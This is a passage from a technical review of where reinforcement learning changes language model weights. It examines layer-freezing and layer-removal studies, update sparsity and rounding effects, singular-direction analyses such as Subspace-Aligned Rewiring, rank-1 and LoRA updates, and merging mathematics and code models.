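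The measurements of change better fit the idea that improvement comes mainly from the middle and late layers. Weight updates were largest in the middle layers in both SFT and reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the models also paid more attention to the image while reasoning, mainly in the middle and late layers. But the freezing results suggest that when those layers can't change, training can produce much of the same improvement by changing other layers.

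### Removing layers before and after training

Reinforcement learning might also move a skill to different layers. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested this by removing layers from four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: pretrained only, trained to follow instructions, fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and trained by reinforcement learning.

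To remove a layer, they set all its attention and MLP weights to zero, so it added nothing to the residual stream. They then tested the model and moved on to the next layer.

In Qwen, removing layer 23 reduced mathematics accuracy the most. In Llama, layers 15 and 18 were critical. Removing any of these layers cut accuracy by 60% to 80%, and the same layers remained critical in all four versions. On trivia questions, the largest drops were 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out.

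When asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, Qwen without layer 23 still wrote fluent text and set up the right calculation, 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 also began sensibly, but then divided 20 by 8 and got 4. These layers may matter more for carrying out arithmetic than for planning a solution, though two examples are weak evidence.

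A model can rely heavily on a layer that does not train well, so reliance and trainability need separate tests. Qwen could no longer write coherent text without layer 1, yet Zhang and colleagues found in the one-layer runs that layers near the input are poor places to train. Layer 23, which Qwen relied on most for mathematics, is well past the middle. It is the 24th of 28 layers, because Nepal and colleagues count from 0. Llama's critical layers, the 16th and 19th of 32, are much closer to the middle.

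Nepal and colleagues infer that pretraining establishes the important layers and later training refines what they do. Their results support the first claim by showing which layers a model's mathematical ability depends on. They don't establish the second, because a layer can stay critical throughout training even if reinforcement learning makes its improvements in other layers.

### Changes inside a model that learned tic-tac-toe

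Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.2 model, each with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to choose moves in tic-tac-toe. The game is small enough for a program to work out the best moves in every position, so the reward needed no human judgement and the changes from training can be examined more closely.

Learning the answer format explains little of the improvement here. When Nagar and Tan forced the untrained models to use the correct format, the models chose a best move in at most 8% of positions. The trained models did so in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup.

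They then examined how the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, represented the boards at different layers. Before training, layer 12, near the middle of the stack, mainly separated boards by whose turn it was. After training, it mainly separated them by how far the game had progressed. The statistic for separation by progress rose from 274 to 2,330, while the one for whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316. Separation by more strategic properties, such as whether a player must block, remained weak.

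The information was there before and after training, so training mainly changed how prominent each kind was. Nagar and Tan intervened in the network and found that the late layers determined the choice of move. This fits the idea that training reorganises information in the middle layers and later layers turn it into an answer. If that is right, the layers where a model's representation changes most can be quite far from the layers that determine its answer.

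The location of the change is less certain than the figures suggest. In the trained model, the statistic for game progress was 2,330 at layer 12, 412 at layer 13 and 1,278 at layer 14. The residual stream should not change so abruptly between layers. The statistic comes from a method that projects high-dimensional data onto two dimensions, which can distort distances, so the projection may have caused some of the jumps.

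### Beyond Qwen models and short tasks

There is broader support for the claim that training one layer can be enough than for the claim that the best layer is in the middle. Jia and colleagues also found that one layer could be enough in two other robot models with different designs, although they trained only one chosen layer in each. Those were the 28th of 36 layers and the 27th of 32, so the results don't support the claim that the best layer is in the middle.

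Some evidence for training the middle layers comes from SFT. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that training only a block of middle layers beat standard LoRA on GSM8K by 10.2% in the best case with OLMo2-7B, a model from outside the Qwen family. But a block is much larger than a single layer, and SFT learns from supplied answers. The result makes a middle-layer pattern in other models more plausible but doesn't show that reinforcement learning would produce it.

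The seven Qwen models are also similar to one another. One developer made both generations, with similar designs and probably much of the same pretraining data. Even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score. If almost any training brings out an ability that Qwen already has, a small change in one layer may do so too. A model that has more to learn might need changes in several layers.

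Running the same layer-by-layer experiment on Llama or OLMo would test this directly. Repeating it on Qwen with random rewards would also help. If the same middle layers still recovered most of the gain, they would probably be good places to strengthen an existing habit, whatever the reward. If they lost their advantage, that would add to the evidence that the model learns from correct rewards in those layers.

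The range of algorithms is also narrow. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and GiGPO are closely related, so agreement between them is weak evidence about PPO with a critic, or about training on one model's successful rollouts and then applying reinforcement learning to another model.

For agents, the evidence is probably limited to fairly short tasks. GiGPO needs states that recur, and Feng and colleagues tested it on household, shopping and search tasks of at most 50 turns. An agent can improve a lot on such tasks by learning the valid commands and a few routines. Repairing a large software project may also require it to keep track of many requirements, design tests and recover from mistakes over a hundred turns. Training one layer might change all of these behaviors, since the robot results show how far a local change can spread, but success on short tasks is weak evidence that it would.

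Testing every layer on such tasks would be expensive. Xiaomi spent $0.9 million on reinforcement learning for the smaller of its two models, so 30 runs of that size would cost about $27 million. A much cheaper first test of whether the middle layers still have an advantage would be three runs, each training a different third of the layers.

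## Which weights change: sparse updates and singular directions

Training one layer at a time shows where a model can learn an improvement, but finding where an ordinary run changes the model requires comparing its weights before and after. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten released models and found that RL had left 68.5% to 96% of them unchanged. They call this share the update sparsity. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

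Six of the ten models learned from fixed sets of preferred answers, mostly paired with rejected ones, using methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The other four learned from rollouts they sampled themselves, mainly in mathematics. In these four, the share of weights that did not change ranged from 68.5% for DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-weight model to 86% for R1-Zero.

In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, the changes were spread fairly evenly across the layers and the matrices within them. They conclude that recovering the fully trained model's behaviour requires updating every layer. The one-layer experiments suggest that this is wrong if "behaviour" means the score. When all the layers are trained, the gradient reaches each one and moves it a little, but a layer trained alone can move further towards the same reward. Training one layer of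 a 28-layer model also produces a very sparse update, since the other 27 layers, or 96%, don't change.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. One run used DPO and the other PRIME, an algorithm that uses process rewards. The PRIME rerun scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for full training, and 90.5% of its weights matched those of the fully trained model. They describe the two models as nearly identical, which overstates the similarity. The frozen weights match automatically, so the 9.5% that differ all come from the roughly 20% that were free to change. Over 40% of those trainable weights therefore ended up with different values, though the differences were small.

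The sparsity of the updates seems to depend on whether the model learns from its own text. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only 7% to 8% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference (68.8% of weights were unchanged without it, compared with 69.8% with it).

A count of changed weights ignores how far each one moved. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) measured this distance in a 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model trained either with GRPO or with SFT on the same school mathematics questions. Both methods moved the query and key matrices most. SFT moved the weights further overall and affected the middle-layer MLPs more than GRPO did. But SFT's learning rate was about 50 times higher, because neither method worked well at the other's rate.

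### How rounding hides small changes

Most of these models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02 the spacing is about 0.00012, so a stored weight can be 0.01990 or 0.02002 but nothing in between. Training must move the weight by about half the spacing, 0.00006, before the stored value changes. One step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which is typically 0.000001, so the stored value changes after about 60 steps in the same direction. For a weight near 0.001, where the spacing is finer, four steps are enough.

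*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the small steps still add up because the training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, which it rounds to 16 bits for generating text. Few weights cross a rounding boundary in any one step; *Draw Once* (2026) cites measurements of 0.4% to 0.5%. The share also depends on the format. In a model with 30 billion weights, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that 2.43% of the weights changed in a 16-bit format with finer spacing but only 0.07% in an 8-bit one.

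Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore argue that the sparsity is partly an artefact of how the weights are stored. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that it mostly vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits.

Zhu and colleagues also object to the earlier counting rule. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.000001 could double and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same. By that rule, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in their collection of models, and SFT left 0.6% to 19%. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than SFT did, but not always most of them.

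### Mathematics and code from one starting model

Five of the models that Zhu and colleagues examined began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so their weights can be compared directly:

| Run | Training tasks | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 53.8 |
| DeepCoder, 1.5B version | Code | 45.5 |
| Archer-Code | Code | 52.5 |
| ProRL | Mixture | 38.4 |
| ProRL, second version | Mixture | 36.3 |

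These runs do not establish that code changes more weights than mathematics, or that a mixture changes more than either. The two code runs differ by 7 points, and Archer-Code is within 1.3 points of the mathematics run. The mixed runs also included logic puzzles, science and instruction following. The first ProRL model trained for more than 3,000 steps, and longer training alone lets more weights cross a rounding boundary. The starting model also matters, since mathematics runs from other starting models left between 62% and 92% of the weights unchanged.

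Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the five runs changed the same weights. They divided the number of weights that two runs both changed by the number that at least one of them changed. In the matrices of the 13th layer, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if each run had changed weights at random.

This average doesn't isolate the comparison between mathematics and code. The five runs make ten pairs, and only two compare the mathematics run with a code run. Seven include at least one mixed run, and one compares the two code runs.

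Rounding alone can also produce overlap. Suppose half the weights in a matrix are small and 80% of them change in any run, while the other half are large and 20% of them change. Two unrelated runs would each change half the weights. If those weights were chosen at random, the overlap would be 0.33, but because both runs change mostly small weights, it would be 0.52. However, Zhu and colleagues found that the changes formed stripes along whole rows or columns, which is harder to explain by rounding unless those rows and columns also hold unusually small weights.

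Mukherjee and colleagues ran a cleaner test with DPO, though it compared mathematics with general chat. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model separately on each kind of data. Of the weights that changed with mathematics data, 67% also changed with chat data, compared with 37% expected by chance. When they kept the chat data and changed only the random seed, the overlap was 61%, with the same 37% expected by chance. Changing the data reduced the overlap no more than changing the seed did. If that also holds for mathematics and code, which weights changed is a poor indicator of what a model has learned. Testing this would require two runs in each domain, with the same algorithm and number of steps.

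### Singular directions

Positions are only one way to describe a change. Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes a matrix by what it does to the vectors that pass through it. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction v_i, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ_i, and sends the result out along the direction u_i. The rank is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero. For example,

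$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix triples the input (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The singular values are 3 and 1, and (1, 1) is the principal direction because its singular value is larger.

Suppose training adds 0.1 to both entries in the left column and subtracts 0.1 from both entries in the right column. The input (1, 1) still gives (3, 3), but (1, −1) now gives (1.2, −0.8) instead of (1, −1). The difference, (0.2, 0.2), lies along the first output direction, so the second input direction now produces some output in that direction too.

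Changing a single weight affects every direction. For example, adding 0.1 to only the top-left entry strengthens both original pieces by 0.05 and creates two connections of 0.05 between them. An update can therefore involve many directions even if it changes few weights. It can also change every weight while following only one direction.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues explain where changes land with three "gates". The first is that each step changes the policy only a little, because the model learns from its own samples and because of clipping or a KL penalty. They show that this limits the change to a matrix:

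$$\|\Delta W\|_F\le\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\mu}}$$

Here ‖ΔW‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, δ is the limit on the shift in the policy's probabilities, and μ is the minimum sensitivity of those probabilities to a change in the weights. The limit applies to a single step, so the weights can still change a lot over many steps.

The second gate is the structure left by pretraining. For the same shift in probabilities, weights can change more in directions where the output is less sensitive to them, so updates are expected to avoid the principal directions, where sensitivity is presumably high. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

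The evidence for the second gate is mixed. Reinforcement learning barely altered the largest singular values or rotated their directions, while SFT altered both. But any small update leaves them nearly unchanged. In the two-by-two example, any update of size 0.2 can rotate the principal directions by at most about 6 degrees. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT updates were 10 to 100 times larger than reinforcement learning updates, which could explain much of the difference between the two methods.

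Zhu and colleagues also examined "principal weights", the entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from only its top singular values. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than expected by chance. However, these weights tend to be large, and rounding hides changes to large numbers. When the researchers excluded the principal weights that were themselves small, the overlap between the remaining ones and the updated weights fell further, as expected if rounding were the only cause.

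In another test, they rotated matrices and reordered attention heads in two layers of a Qwen3-4B model without changing its output. The positions that training then changed in those layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance. They call this strong causal evidence, but reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, so the match would disappear even if training had changed the same heads as before.

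Freezing weights during training avoids the rounding problem. On four mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 58.6% after 500 steps of full training, 56.9% when only the non-principal half of the weights could change, and 55.4% when only the principal half could. This order fits the theory, but training a random 74% of the weights also gave 56.9%, and the differences are small and come from single runs.

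The account extends beyond mathematics and code. Zhu and colleagues examined six agents, including models that Feng and colleagues trained with GiGPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, and others trained for web research and software repair. In the layers they show, the singular values again barely changed and the updates avoided principal weights.

### Subspace-Aligned Rewiring

A July 2026 study seems to point the other way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, argue that the useful part of an update lies within the starting model's top singular directions. Their method, Subspace-Aligned Rewiring (SAR), edits a model after training. It subtracts the starting weights W₀ from the trained ones, keeps the k largest singular pieces of the difference, ΔW_k, and projects them onto the top k singular directions of W₀:

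$$M=U_k^{\top}\,\Delta W_k\,V_k,\qquad W_{\text{SAR}}=W_0+U_k M V_k^{\top}$$

The columns of U_k and V_k are the top output and input directions of W₀. The diagonal entries of M strengthen or weaken existing pieces, and the off-diagonal entries connect the input direction of one piece to the output direction of another. In the two-by-two example, the column update gives an M whose only nonzero entry is an off-diagonal 0.2. SAR would discard that update with k = 1, but it would keep any update with k = 2 because two directions span the whole space. The claim is therefore informative only when k is small.

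Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest k that roughly preserved the trained model's score. The last two columns below give the share of the training gain that survived:

| Run | Directions kept | AIME 2024, before → after training (%) | After SAR (%) | Gain kept, AIME 2024 | Gain kept, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 1% | 31.7 → 40.3 | 40.2 | 99% | 89% |
| Polaris, 4B | 10% | 72.5 → 78.8 | 78.0 | 88% | 75% |
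| OLMo-3.1-Think, 32B | 1% | 74.5 → 79.6 | 78.9 | 87% | 87% |
| OLMo-3 from a pretrained model, 7B | 30% | 22.1 → 50.2 | 49.0 | 96% | 98% |

The reported figure of over 99% of performance kept is a share of the final score, so it looks better than a share of the gain would. The only run that started from a purely pretrained model needed 30% of the directions, perhaps because it had much more to learn.

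In controls on DeepScaleR, keeping only the diagonal of M gave 30.7%, slightly below the starting model, while keeping only the off-diagonal entries gave 38.5%. New connections between singular directions therefore seem to matter more than strengthening existing ones. Projecting the update onto random directions instead of the pretrained ones still gave 36.7%. The pretrained directions work better than random ones, but more than half the gain remains without them.

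Zhang and colleagues also report that SAR improves pass@k. On AIME 2024, the edited DeepScaleR scored higher than the fully trained model from k = 2, and the edited OLMo model did so from k = 4. The difference in the number of problems solved is small. With 256 attempts per problem, the edited DeepScaleR solved 26 of 30 and the fully trained one solved 25. In a separate test with 32 attempts, both solved 23 and the starting model solved 24.

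For agentic coding, Zhang and colleagues applied SAR to an unnamed in-house model, keeping 1% of the directions. Scores rose in six of seven tests, which covered five benchmarks, two of them run in two harnesses each. The average gain was 2.5 points. The largest relative gain was 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the score rose from 19.4% to 24.3%, or by about four tasks. The paper doesn't give the model's scores before its coding training, so the results don't show how much that training had contributed. It also calls the update that SAR edited "post-training", which may include more than reinforcement learning.

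### Whether the two accounts conflict

Zhu and colleagues find that updates avoid principal weights, which are positions in a matrix, while Zhang and colleagues find that the useful part of the update lies in principal directions. Both can be true because changing a single position affects every direction.

The first result also concerns the size of the change, while the second concerns its effect. If an update were spread evenly over all directions, projecting it onto the top 1% of both input and output directions would keep about a ten-thousandth of its squared size. An update could therefore put several times that share in the principal directions and still lie almost entirely outside them. A small change in the principal directions might matter a great deal, because the layer amplifies those directions most.

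*GCPO* (2026) comes closer to contradicting SAR because it also measures directions. It cites earlier findings that the total update lies mostly outside the top singular directions, and reports that sudden increases in overlap with those directions often precede a drop in validation accuracy. Artificially increasing the overlap lowered accuracy, and larger increases lowered it more. This is compatible with SAR if a small change in the principal directions helps and a large one harms, but no one has shown how large a change has to be before it does harm.

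Both groups analysed DeepScaleR, so a direct test is possible. It would measure what share of the update SAR keeps, then add only the discarded part to the starting model and score the result. If that part also recovered most of the gain, the principal directions would be sufficient but not necessary, as single layers seem to be.

### Rank-1 updates and why LoRA can suffice

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is weaker evidence against LoRA, which limits an update to a low rank, than it seems, because rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, whatever its size. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 1 has rank 1,001, although one direction is ten times stronger than any other. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found a similar pattern in real updates, with one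 large singular value followed by a long, slowly falling tail. The component with the largest singular value mattered most for reasoning, even though it held less than half of the update's size.

Rounding can raise the rank too. The matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) has rank 1, because the first row is twice the second. If rounding changes the 1 to 0, the rank becomes 2.

Cai and colleagues took only the first piece of each matrix's update, enlarged it to match the size of the full update, and added it to the starting model. Across models of 7 to 32 billion weights, this gave about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. As before, the percentage is a share of the total score rather than of the gain from training. Updates from SFT and distillation needed many more pieces.

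The weights also seem to follow a simple path during training. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained three Qwen models on MATH for 500 steps and saved the weights at every step. For each weight matrix, they looked for a single pattern of change that could describe all the saved versions when scaled by different amounts. This is a different sense of rank 1, because the pattern itself can be a full-rank matrix. In most matrices, the pattern's strength grew almost linearly during training.

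They then extended that line from the first 15–20% of training to predict the rest. The predicted models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on MATH, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% for the fully trained ones. On the smallest model, extending the raw weights without first finding the pattern scored only about a point lower, so the steady direction of the weight changes probably accounts for most of the success. Training and testing used only mathematics, and a Qwen model's mathematics score can rise for reasons unrelated to new skill.

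Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, compared trained models with a linear approximation, which predicts a model's outputs from the starting model's gradients and the total weight change. The approximation worked well for both mathematics and code, with a KL divergence from the trained model of 0.06 for DeepScaleR and 0.125 for the small DeepCoder. It worked poorly for the SFT that produced their starting model, where the divergence was 12.73. The approximation also began to fail when Nguyen and colleagues trained a model for a long time on hard problems only. That model learned to solve more problems that its starting model had never solved, but forgot some easy ones.

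If most of the benefit comes from a few directions in each matrix, a small adapter can learn it. Zhu and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. The adapter also has little to store from the reward, because a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit per rollout. Surge AI's run on Kimi used partial credit, but even at ten bits per rollout, its 13,800 rollouts would supply only about 138,000 bits. Its adapter adds more trainable parameters than that to a single large matrix. The run shows that LoRA can work for long software tasks, but not that it works as well as full training, because there was no full-training run for comparison.

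Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab also expected gains from PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues tested it in mathematics on a Qwen and a Llama model and found no clear gain and frequent collapses at higher learning rates. They take this as support for their theory. Another possible reason for the collapses is that PiSSA builds its adapter from the largest singular values, so the same learning rate can change the weights more than in ordinary LoRA.

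### Merging a mathematics model and a code model

Two models trained from the same starting point can be combined by adding both sets of weight changes to it. Simple averaging often weakens both skills. TIES, an established alternative, drops small changes and resolves those with opposite signs, and DARE randomly drops some changes and enlarges the rest. Zhang and colleagues instead applied SAR to the mathematics model's changes and added the result to the code model, which they left whole. The table gives pass@1 in percent:

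| Model | AIME 2024, 1.5B | LiveCodeBench, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 14B | LiveCodeBench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 23.0 | 67.7 | 54.2 |
| Trained on mathematics | 40.3 | 27.2 | 74.3 | 56.7 |
| Trained on code | 39.5 | 31.8 | 71.0 | 61.0 |
| Averaged | 36.3 | 31.8 | 71.0 | 54.6 |
| TIES | 42.1 | 31.4 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| DARE and TIES | 40.1 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 64.3 |
| SAR | 43.4 | 32.3 | 74.4 | 63.4 |

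The smaller models are Archer-Code and DeepScaleR, and the larger code model is DeepCoder. SAR matched or beat the better specialist in both domains, but at 14 billion weights it led in mathematics by only 0.1 points, and DARE with TIES did better on code. At the smaller size, adding the low-rank mathematics update without the projection gave the same code score but only 36.3% on AIME, so the pretrained directions clearly helped there. Code training alone raised the small model's AIME score by 7.8 points, almost as much as mathematics training did, so the two runs had much in common even before merging.

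SAR may also reduce interference between domains within a single mixed run, though the gain that suggests this is small. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think was trained on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat together. Keeping 1% of the directions raised its LiveCodeBench score from 67.6% to 69.1%, while instruction following fell from 92.4% to 92.1%. The same low-rank update without the projection reached 68.2% on LiveCodeBench, so about 0.9 of the 1.5 points came from the projection.

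SAR works less well when training has changed the model more. On a mathematics run of more than 4,000 steps, it reached about 43% on AIME 2024, compared with 52% for the fully trained model. Zhang and colleagues also report that the projection preserves less of the performance from direct reinforcement learning on code, as in DeepCoder, than from mathematics, though they give no score. They suggest that this training has to teach input and output conventions, exact formatting and the handling of edge cases, which the starting model's main directions may not yet represent. Another code model had first learned those conventions through SFT, and projecting its later reinforcement learning update onto the fine-tuned model's directions recovered its full performance.
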